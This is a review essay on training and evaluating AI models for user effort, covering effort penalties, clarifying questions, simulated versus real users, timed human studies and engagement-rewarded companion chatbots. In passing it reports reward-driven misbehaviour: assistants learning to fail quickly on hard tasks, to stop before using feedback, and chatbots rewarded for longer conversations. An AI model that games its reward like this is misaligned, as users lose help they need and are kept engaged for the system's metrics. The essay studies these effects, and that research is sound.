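| Coding | Everything the function must do | Answers to questions, and the main fault in a draft |
| Writing | The author's notes and the target length | The minimum needed to answer a question, and the main fault in a draft |

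The coding and writing tasks came from CollabLLM, an earlier training method. At the end of each conversation, a program scored the result. In maths the score was 1 or 0. In coding it was the share of tests the code passed, and in writing it was the text's overlap in wording with a real article the assistant never saw.

### Ask, draft or commit

In each round the assistant writes a short private plan and then chooses to ask, draft or commit. If it asks, the user sees a single question. If it commits, it submits the last draft the user saw and the conversation ends.

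If the assistant writes a draft, it doesn't show it to the user right away. It first writes the reply it expects from the user. Fixed rules label this reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, based mainly on question marks and words such as "wrong", "still" and "instead". If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times, before showing the result.

In one example, the assistant asked about the tone of an article and then wrote a draft. It predicted that the user would find the section on Ultron, a film villain, too weak, so it rewrote that section before showing the draft. The user accepted the first draft they saw. An assistant that didn't use this procedure answered the same request immediately, and its user had to read three long drafts and write two corrections.

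The assistant learns to predict replies by comparing its predictions with the simulated user's actual replies. After each conversation, the researchers also have the simulated user reply to the discarded drafts. On coding tasks, the overlap in words between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 on a scale of 0 to 100. An assistant trained without this step ended at 13.

### The price of a turn

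The effort penalty in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* depends on three quantities:

effort = 0.5 × (user messages / limit) + 0.1 × (user's text / allowance) + 0.4 × (assistant's visible text / allowance)

Each text ratio stops rising at 1. The reward is then

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

The coding tasks have a limit of 6 rounds and allowances of 2,000 tokens for the user and 600 for the assistant. If the user sends 3 messages totalling 100 tokens and the assistant shows 450 tokens, effort is 0.25 + 0.005 + 0.30, or about 0.56, which lowers the reward by 0.0056. One more user message lowers the reward by about 0.0008, not counting its text, so it is worthwhile if it raises the share of tests passed by even a tenth of a percentage point. In the restaurant system, an extra turn had to raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

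The penalty's weights reflect the user's time poorly. In coding tasks, it penalizes a token written by the assistant about 13 times as heavily as one written by the user, although people type more slowly than they read. A separate penalty for each message partly offsets this. The penalty on text is also capped, so text beyond the limit adds nothing to it. In writing tasks, the formula as written sets the assistant's limit at 900 tokens for the whole conversation, and the trained assistant showed the user 960 on average. Hidden drafts add no penalty either, though the user has to wait for them.

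### Why a weight of 0.01 still acts

A penalty of at most 0.01 looks too small to change anything. It has an effect because Zeng and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which favours whatever scores above its group's average. Here each group is four conversations about the same task, and each conversation gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

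The further the advantage is from zero, the more strongly training encourages or discourages the assistant's choices in that conversation. Suppose the four conversations have effort costs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Effort | Reward if all succeed | Advantage | Reward if the last one fails | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.998 | +1.16 | 0.998 | +0.504 |
| 0.4 | 0.996 | +0.39 | 0.996 | +0.500 |
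| 0.6 | 0.994 | −0.39 | 0.994 | +0.496 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | −1.16 | −0.008 | −1.500 |

When all four conversations succeed, their rewards differ only in steps of 0.002, but dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0026, still produces large advantages. When one conversation fails, the standard deviation rises to about 0.5, and differences in effort barely affect the advantages. The penalty therefore works as a tie-breaker, and the assistant learns to save effort mostly on tasks it can already do.

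The effort penalty's weight matters only when task scores differ within a group. If every conversation in the group succeeds, a weight of 0.001 or 0.1 would produce practically the same advantages as 0.01.

The same arithmetic causes a problem when all four conversations fail. The failure that took the least effort gets +1.16, so the assistant learns to fail quickly on problems that are too hard for it. Any penalty on time can create this incentive to give up early, and reducing the penalty's weight doesn't remove it.

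### What the penalty and the predictions changed

Zeng and colleagues trained versions of the assistant without the penalty, without the prediction training, and without either. They also trained a plain baseline, which had the same penalized reward but no planning, predicting or hidden drafts. Each cell gives the task score out of 100, then the average number of tokens that the assistant showed per conversation:

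| Trained with | Maths | Coding | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty and prediction | 79.6, 541 | 51.1, 460 | 19.1, 960 |
| Prediction only | 82.2, 871 | 54.4, 527 | 19.2, 1,396 |
| Penalty only | 77.8, 290 | 47.0, 571 | 18.0, 1,198 |
| Neither | 77.2, 581 | 48.1, 550 | 18.1, 1,168 |
| Plain baseline | 74.1, 2,255 | 48.9, 253 | 17.9, 353 |

Removing the penalty from the full method raised the scores but lengthened the visible text by 15% to 61%. The gains of 2.5 points in maths and 3.4 in coding are uncertain because the individual scores have standard errors of about 1.6 and 3 points, so the penalty may have reduced quality little or not at all. In writing, the penalty substantially reduced the user's effort. Every conversation without it ran to the six-round limit, with five user replies. With the penalty, the user replied 3.9 times on average and had about 330 fewer words to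 read, which would save a person about 80 seconds.

Without prediction training, the penalty had much less effect. It halved the visible text in maths but slightly lengthened it in coding and writing. The weaker effect may be because an assistant that can't foresee objections has few ways to avoid them.

With the penalty in place, adding prediction training cut the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. In maths the number hardly changed, while the visible text grew from 290 tokens to 541, with a gain of 1.8 points. These counts exclude conversations in which the user never had to reply, about two thirds of the total in maths, so they don't measure whether the assistant was right the first time more often.

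The trained assistant seldom asked questions. Questions made up none of its actions in maths, 3% in coding and 33% in writing, where the opening request left most of the article unspecified. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus that kept all three actions in use, the assistant asked more questions and scored lower in every domain. In maths, questions rose from none to 22% of actions, and the score dropped from 79.6 to 72.6.

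### Assistants that stop too early

In coding and writing, the plain baseline stopped after its first program or draft and never used the user's feedback. It looks like the most efficient assistant in the table because it showed the fewest tokens and its coding score was close to the others. When its first program failed a test, its average score stayed at 30. The full method raised its average to 46 by the end of the conversations that it began with a failing program. A real user of the baseline would have had to repair the program alone, and the effort formula doesn't count that work.

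The penalty probably didn't cause this behaviour, because the model also stopped at its first draft before any training. But the penalty gave the model no reason to change.

In another experiment, a reward for efficiency does seem to have made an assistant stop early. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters to ask questions partway through its reasoning. A wrong answer earned nothing. A correct answer earned a base reward, plus a bonus if the assistant had asked at least one question:

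bonus = base × efficiency × helpfulness

A judge model rated the helpfulness of the questions from 0 to 1. Efficiency was 1 for one question and fell by 0.25 for each further question, reaching 0 at five.

On maths problems with vague opening requests, the model trained with this bonus answered 32.7% correctly after asking 1.8 questions on average. Without the bonus, accuracy was 27.5%. With only the efficiency part, it was 25.1%, because the model answered before it had enough information. The number of questions rose early in training, then fell as the model learned to finish early. With only the helpfulness part, the model asked the most questions, 2.63 on average.

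The large penalty for each question helps explain the early stopping. Suppose the base reward is 1 and the bonus depends on efficiency alone. A correct answer earns 2 after one question and 1.75 after two. If the second question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 33%, asking it lowers the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.58, so the model learns not to ask. With the smaller penalty in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a gain of 3 percentage points would easily justify another question. Chen and colleagues rewarded efficiency only when the answer was correct, so the model gained nothing by failing quickly, but the penalty was still large enough to discourage useful questions.

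The formula also gives a higher reward for a correct answer after one good question than for a correct answer after none. That may be why the trained model asked too readily in another test. It asked for clarification on 49% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on 29% of clear ones, compared with 4%.

Eight members of the research group compared the trained model with the original in a blind test. They preferred the trained model 52% of the time and the original 20%, and the rest were ties. Every problem in the test lacked a fact needed to solve it, so asking the user was always the right choice.

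### Charging more for harder questions

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* applies the same penalty to every user message of a given length, but some questions are much harder to answer than others. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) base the penalty on how much work a question makes for the user. They had a model shorten detailed software bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, then gave the agent the short version and the simulated user the original.

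A question is easy if the original report contains the answer, and a session with only easy questions earns a bonus of 0.05. A question that the user can't answer carries a penalty of 0.1, since the user has spent time thinking about it for nothing. The penalty is 0.5 for a question that would require the user to read code or documentation.

In a preliminary experiment, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session with no bonus or penalty, and 51% of them were good. The penalties cut this to 0.81 questions and raised the share of good ones to 90%, but the number of good questions fell from 2.4 to 0.7. Adding the bonus raised it to 1.0. Asking fewer good questions doesn't seem to have hurt the agents' work. In the main experiment, where agents had to find the functions that needed changing, they scored 56.3 with the reward for easy questions and 53.4 without it.

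Sun and colleagues then gave the agents to 33 people with programming experience. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of their ratings. Its overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. But participants reported more high-effort questions from it than from the other agents, although it had asked almost none in simulation. The simulated user's estimates of effort were evidently wrong for some questions. Participants also complained about generic questions and about an agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

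### Users who never leave

The main objection to all this training is that simulated users don't tire, skim or leave as people do. A language model reads a 1,000-word draft as readily as a 50-word one. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, the maths user's prompt forbids it to end the conversation, and the coding user's prompt describes it as cooperative.

Tiredness may be the least serious part of the objection, because the effort formula penalizes text and turns whether or not the simulated user minds them. Users who leave are a harder problem. If one user in five gives up after a bad first draft, that draft lowers the expected task score by up to 0.2. With a simulated user who never leaves, the draft only adds one more exchange, for a penalty of roughly 0.002 including its text. Training would then penalize bad drafts up to about a hundred times too lightly. Real users may also leave when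 they get a question instead of an answer, and training would penalize questions too lightly as well, so it isn't obvious whether the assistant would learn to ask too often or too rarely.

People also skim, so they might miss a mistake in the middle of a long draft that a simulated user who reads everything would usually notice. The simulation then makes long drafts look safer than they are.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated users tended to give all the details at once and seldom pushed back when something went wrong. The agent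 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The researchers also wrote a prompt based on these findings to make one simulator more lifelike, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The people in that study were paid to play customers with an assigned goal, so they too had a reason to stay. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a simulated customer the start of each conversation and compared its next message with the real one. Among customers who ended up not buying, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested made it more reluctant overall, but too reluctant when it played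 customers who did buy. These figures come from sales conversations and may not apply to people who want help with an essay, but predicting who will leave is probably difficult there too.

Researchers can specify by hand that a simulated user may leave the conversation. Pranav M R and colleagues trained with a user who may stop answering at any point, and the prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) lets the user quit when frustrated. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines impatience as insults, threats and demands to hurry. Real users may do any of these things, but researchers need data on people to know how often.

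Simulated users can still be useful for comparing assistants, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) calls them an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluation. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The versions compared in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* differ by only 2 to 4 points, measured with a single simulated user, so another one might rank them differently.

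### Whether the training carries over to people

An unrealistic simulated user could still teach an assistant something useful. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people work on writing tasks and choose between the assistants' replies.

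One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to play a person. Training with it raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The other simulated user was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, and people preferred the assistant trained with it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. On a benchmark of real requests, using a larger model as the simulated user helped only if that model had been fine-tuned on real messages.

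This is a reason to be cautious about the results on effort, because *Collaborative Theory of Mind* and *Reasoning While Asking* both used simulated users of the first kind. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested their assistant with people. Their method may also depend more than most on the simulated user, since it trains the assistant to predict that user's replies, and people are less predictable.

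Fine-tuning simulators on real messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. The four specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 47 and 67 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while the best general model scored 76. Zhou and colleagues think the specialized simulators had trouble following complex role instructions. An effort penalty needs a simulated user that both writes like a person and follows its role instructions, because one that loses track of its assigned goal will make good questions look useless.

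Suh and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the conversation, with no penalty for the user's effort. Some participants found the better-trained assistant's replies too long when they wanted something brief, and liked the untrained assistant for being direct. The study required everyone to continue for at least five turns, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have left sooner.

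## Timed studies with people

Tests with simulated users can measure how much text a conversation takes, but not how many minutes a person spends on it. Two training studies have measured those minutes by giving people either the trained assistant or the same model before that training.

### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows

CollabLLM is the earlier training method whose coding and writing tasks *Collaborative Theory of Mind* reused. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, wanted the reward for a reply to depend on where the conversation goes next. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The program does this three times and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score is

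task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score measures the final result, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The tokens are those the user reads and writes. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

λ was 0.0005 for coding and maths and 0.0001 for documents, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.5 or 0.1. That is a much higher price than in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, where a conversation that used its whole allowance lost 0.01. But the penalty stops rising at 1, which a maths conversation reaches at 2,000 tokens. The untrained model's maths conversations averaged 3,400 tokens in testing, so any text past the cap would have been free.

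The interactivity term can work against the penalty. The judge's instructions allow the top rating only for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, so a model can also raise its reward by asking more questions.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens, without giving details. The untrained model writes code that also lowercases the text and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. A judge that rates the two replies without seeing what follows prefers the code. After two more simulated turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answers lead to a program that passes every test.

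The team trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared them with the original model. They also tested the original with a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions and to keep the user's reading and typing to a minimum. Each cell gives the task score out of 100, then the assistant's tokens per simulated conversation:

| | Documents | Coding | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
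| Untrained | 32.2, 2,490 | 9.3, 1,590 | 11.0, 3,400 |
| Untrained, with the prompt | 35.0, 2,180 | 11.0, 1,510 | 12.5, 2,900 |
| Trained (online DPO) | 36.8, 2,000 | 13.0, 1,310 | 16.5, 2,370 |

The trained model did better on every task with less text, though its scores in coding and maths were still low.

### Writing with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the untrained model, the prompted one or CollabLLM, without knowing which model they were using. They made some notes first, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, rating it after every three.

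People who used CollabLLM rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. About 57% of them rated the document "very good", compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model. CollabLLM users spent 10.4% less time than people with the untrained model and 15.6% less than people with the prompted model. Conversations averaged 28 minutes including breaks, so a 10.4% reduction is about three minutes.

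Together, the two percentages imply that the prompted assistant took people about 6% longer than the untrained one. In simulation, it had produced 12% less text on document tasks, so anyone relying on the simulated token counts would have expected it to save time. Repeated questions may explain why it didn't, as one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

The three-minute saving is uncertain. Each assistant had roughly 67 users, and people differ a lot in how long they take to write a story. If their times had a standard deviation of ten minutes, a three-minute gap between two groups of that size would be less than twice its standard error. The task instructions also included a notice that the team had made the assistants' responses ten times faster. If the mix of assistants differed before and after that change, differences in waiting time could have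 distorted the comparison.

The study probably understated the possible saving because it required at least eight exchanges, even when an assistant could have finished the document in four. It also can't show whether the token penalty was responsible, because no participants used a version trained without it.

### Training on a limited number of questions

In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues reported an assistant that asks questions about a picture before an image generator draws it. The assistant saved people time even though its reward included no penalty for time or text.

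The researchers started from detailed descriptions of 479 photographs and had a model split each description into at least 20 details. They then hid between 1 and 15 of these details and had another model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. One request described a yellow caution sign on a pole and two birds on a nearby light pole, but left out the black horse and buggy shown on the sign.

The assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, asked as many questions as there were hidden details. The simulated user had the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked, one detail at a time. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details it included. Because the number of questions was fixed, the assistant could raise its reward only by learning more from each one.

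With a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 28% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78%. When the models couldn't ask questions, the untrained one recovered 15% and the trained one 14%, so training had improved the model's questions without making it better at guessing.

The team trained a second version with a simulated impatient user, who could stop at any point and answered about two thirds of the questions on average. When tested with impatient users, this version recovered 66% of the details and the version trained with patient users recovered 69%, so training with impatient users gave no clear advantage. One possible reason is that the simulation set the user's patience at random before the conversation began, so the quality of the questions didn't affect how soon the user stopped.

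Both trained versions tended to stop too early when they could choose how many questions to ask. They recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they asked one question per hidden detail. In the test with people, the user decided when to stop, so this weakness didn't come up.

### Seventy-six people and 456 pictures

The preregistered study compared the untrained model with the version trained on patient users. In each round, participants saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to reproduce it as closely as possible. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop at any point. The image generator produced a single picture at the end. Each of the 76 participants did six rounds, three with each assistant in random order, so differences between people mostly cancel out.

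| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description to reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, picture to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show the gain in similarity to the target from the participant's first prompt to the result, as measured by an embedding model. The trained assistant produced about twice the gain in 18% less time. The gains are small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher similarity score may not mean a more satisfied user.

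Participants had to read and write more with the trained assistant, even though it asked fewer questions. After statistical adjustment, its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more of the form "What specific details should be included...?" One would expect this from a limit on the number of questions but not on their length. In an audit of the simulated conversations, 31% of the answers this version received contained two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was instructed to give only one.

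It isn't clear why people stopped sooner. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel the assistant knows enough. They may also have got tired of open-ended questions that needed a full sentence in reply, but the study didn't measure how tiring the questions were. Stopping after fewer questions didn't lower quality on average.

Both assistants asked a question at every turn, so the study compares good questions with worse ones. It doesn't show how either compares with an assistant that draws the picture immediately and lets the user ask for changes. The participants could also answer by looking at the photograph. Someone who wants a picture for a poster may have to decide what the background should be, which could take longer.

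### Where the 94 seconds came from

The drop in the number of questions can explain almost all of the time saved. In a regression, each additional question added 46 seconds to a round, so 2.09 fewer questions would save about 97 seconds. Among rounds with the same number of questions, those with the trained assistant took 2 seconds longer. The standard error was 31 seconds, so the true difference could easily be a minute in either direction. The 46-second estimate may also be too high, because people chose how many questions to answer, and those who answered more may have been more careful about everything.

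Those 46 seconds include waiting for the question, reading it, studying the photograph and typing an answer. Reading and typing can't explain the saving, since participants had 72 more words to read or type in total. Reading 72 words takes about 18 seconds, and typing them takes longer. Time spent waiting, looking or thinking must therefore have fallen by more than 94 seconds.

Shorter waits probably account for some of the difference in time, because the trained model did less hidden reasoning. It generated 2,698 tokens per round, compared with 5,563 for the untrained model. That would save 29 seconds of waiting per round at 100 tokens a second, or 57 seconds at 50. The study's software logged the delay of every model call, but the paper reports only token counts and total time, so the published data don't show how much of the total was waiting and how much was the user's own work.

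For training, it matters whether people saved time by waiting less or by having less to work out. A faster computer would remove most of the waiting without any change to the assistant, but only better questions from the assistant could leave people with less to work out. The time they spent composing answers may even have risen.

### How well people judge their own time

Asking users how much time an assistant saves them is easier than timing them, but their answers can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and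 afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025. The gap between what the developers believed and the measured effect is more relevant here. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But to judge how much time AI had saved, they had to compare each task with a version of it they never did.

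Developers also reported the measured times themselves, but they recorded them one task at a time, and the team had screen recordings of much of the work. The recordings show that developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. Some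 also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. The same habit makes it hard to estimate how much users lose by waiting.

In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. This would mean 67% less time per task, far more than either trial measured, although the people and tools were different. The same respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected such a gap because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this doesn't save a week if the researcher would otherwise not have built it.

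METR's staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. A developer who rewarded an assistant for the time users think it saves could train one that slows them down.

### Longer answers and harder tasks

CollabLLM and the picture assistant both differed from their untrained versions in several ways, so neither study isolates the effect of answer length. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) provides a hint about that effect from students' responses to an AI tutor. Each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. For a student with a 50% chance of understanding, 20% lower odds would reduce that chance to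 44%.

If longer replies cause confusion, 100 surplus words take more of a student's time than the 25 seconds needed to read them, because a confused student needs another explanation. But the researchers didn't vary the length, and a tutor may well write more for a student who is already lost. They also found that among replies of the same length, concrete elaboration went with better understanding. They call for experiments that vary length and concreteness separately, which would show whether cutting words helps or whether the tutor should use the same number differently.

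Task difficulty can also change the result. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) timed people making industrial decisions with either a chatbot or a dashboard. People were faster with the chatbot on the easiest of three tasks, but not on the hardest. A study with only one of those tasks would have missed this change. The picture study used only one kind of task, and CollabLLM's used three kinds of writing, so neither shows whether its time saving would hold for debugging a program or planning a trip.

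### Checking after the clock stops

An assistant can also save time by making people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions before seeing a language model's response spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing it, compared with 81 seconds for those who didn't. The first group also took about 27% less time to evaluate the response.

A shorter review makes sense if the questions improved the response, but participants who had answered questions also spent less time on responses that contained errors. They may have trusted the response more because they had helped to specify it. The 26 seconds exclude the time they spent answering the questions. Review times varied about twice as much in the group without questions, so a few very slow readers may account for some of the difference.

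*Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links between related parts of a document, such as a passage and the figure it discusses. People with the links gave better answers but took about as long as people without them. The researchers suggest that participants with the links may have found details faster and spent the saved time double-checking. If so, measuring time alone would miss the benefit.

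In the two training studies, the work ended when the participant submitted a document or received a picture. Nobody had to publish the blog post or send the personal statement to an employer. CollabLLM saved people about three minutes per document. If it also caused one more document in ten to contain a mistake that took half an hour to fix, the average saving would disappear. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the study couldn't have detected it.

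Both studies were also short. People spent about half an hour with CollabLLM and just under an hour on the six pictures. Regular users might learn to include the missing details in their first request, which would make the questions less useful. They might also get used to the questions and answer them faster.

Other people do some of the checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers continued to produce more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all rose several times faster. These are observational figures from a vendor, and other changes at the companies may have contributed. If one developer finishes an hour sooner but a colleague spends an extra hour on the review, timing only the first developer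 would show a saving where there was none.

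## Field experiments that reward longer conversations

The training methods described so far either ignore the user's time or penalize the assistant for using more of it. Some companies that run social chatbots, which people use for companionship and entertainment, have instead rewarded longer conversations. Their tests on live users also show whether people who talk for longer are more likely to come back.

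### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014, and by July 2018 it had 660 million users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that the team designed it to raise the average number of conversation turns per session. The first version averaged 5 turns. The average reached 23 in August 2016 and stayed there for the next two versions. By comparison, conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's study, and conversations with digital assistants lasted 1 to 3.

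A chatbot can raise this number with unhelpful replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which usually get another message. Zhou and colleagues respond that they average over one to six months, and that few people keep returning to a chatbot that does this. But people who leave no longer count toward a per-session average, so the argument depends on the number of active users, which the team also tracked.

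The team also added skills that shortened conversations, such as controlling the lights at home. They accepted fewer turns per session because they expected people to trust a useful companion more and keep using it for longer.

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier overview of the project, treats long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to its users. It reports a record session of 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. The team evidently had some doubts about such sessions, because they introduced a 30-minute timeout to make users take breaks for their health. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed when a user tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m.

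### Conversation length as one reward among many

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tested conversation length against other signs of a good conversation. They let people chat with a range of small dialogue models and collected about 45,000 pairs of messages and replies. From these they computed 30 possible rewards, including laughter, positive sentiment and length. The length reward for reply number n in a conversation of N turns was

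reward = γ^(N − n) × N

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for earlier replies. If γ is 0.5, the last reply in a ten-turn conversation earns 10, the one before it earns 5, and the first earns about 0.02. The formula therefore gives the most credit to the reply after which the user left.

Users could vote individual replies up or down. The length reward was no higher for replies with upvotes, so Jaques and colleagues left it out of their combined reward. They also trained models on one reward at a time and had crowd workers chat with them. The workers rated each model on five seven-point scales, for a maximum of 35 points. The team did this with two starting models:

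| Reward used in training | First starting model | Second starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Less repetition by the chatbot | 15.5 | not tested |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Questions from the chatbot | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Upvotes | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Laughter from the user | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Conversation length | not tested | 13.6 |

None of the rewards improved the ratings. The rewards for avoiding repetition and eliciting positive sentiment lowered them least, but most scores have a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the order is uncertain. Jaques and colleagues suspect that too little data led the trained models to repeat the few kinds of reply that had earned high rewards. The models were also very small by current standards. The results don't support rewarding length, but they are only weak evidence against it.

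### The Chai experiment

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) used far more data. The researchers worked with Chai, an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and a record of what the user did next.

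The team turned this behaviour into labels, so nobody had to rate the replies. Under the first label, a reply was good if the user then sent at least two more messages. Under the second, it was good if the user did not press the button that generates a different reply. The third label required both.

They then trained a separate reward model on each label. Each was a copy of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained to predict its label from the last 256 tokens of the conversation. The chatbot was about 50 times larger and did not change. It wrote four replies to every message, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

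For the main test, the team split new users into four groups, one for each reward model and one without any, and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes relative to the group without a reward model:

| Replies selected for | Conversation length | Replies the user retried | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
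| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention gains in the last column are relative. If 10% of users without a reward model were still active on day 30, the three reward models would have raised that to 11.2%, 12.5% and 13.0%. Each relative gain has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. If those margins are standard errors, the gap between the first two rows is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The combined label's lead over the no-retry label could easily be due to chance.

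### Why the length signal did worst

Selecting for continued conversation lengthened conversations the most but did the least for retention. One likely reason is that the continued-conversation label counts the last replies in a conversation as failures, even when the user left because their bus arrived. It also counts a reply as a success if the user sends two more messages to complain about it. Retries should be a more reliable signal because a user who retries is judging one particular reply.

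Deciding to send another message is also different from deciding to open the app again next month. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that search systems treat the number of turns in a session as a sign of short-term engagement and the number of sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. Ending a reply with a question can prompt the user to send another message without giving them a reason to return later.

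These explanations don't account for everything in the table. The model that selected for continued conversation reduced retries slightly more than the one trained to avoid them, so the second model must have improved something else that brought people back. It might, for example, have avoided the worst replies, those that make someone give up on an app, while leaving more of the mildly disappointing ones. This can't be confirmed from the published averages.

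Selecting for longer conversations still raised retention by 12%, so they did not drive users away overall. But a developer who chose between the first two reward models by conversation length alone would have picked the one that kept fewer users.

The choice would matter even more for an assistant that people use to get things done. When an assistant's answer settles a question, the user usually leaves, so Chai's first label would count that answer as a failure. Avoiding retries suits such an assistant better, because each retry makes the user wait for and read a second answer. But this signal would still miss users who put up with a poor answer or correct it themselves.

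Even people who chat for fun dislike waiting. When Irvine and colleagues delayed Chai's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

### Long sessions and frequent sessions

Microsoft ran Zo, a chatbot built on XiaoIce's technology, in North America from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examined the complete chat logs of 2,000 Zo users. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

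Long conversations might tire people, or satisfy them so that they feel no need to come back. Zo's poor memory is another possible cause. Brinkman and Grudin mention people who confided in Zo and found a day later that it remembered nothing. Some people may also have had a fixed amount of free time, which they used either in one evening or over several weeks.

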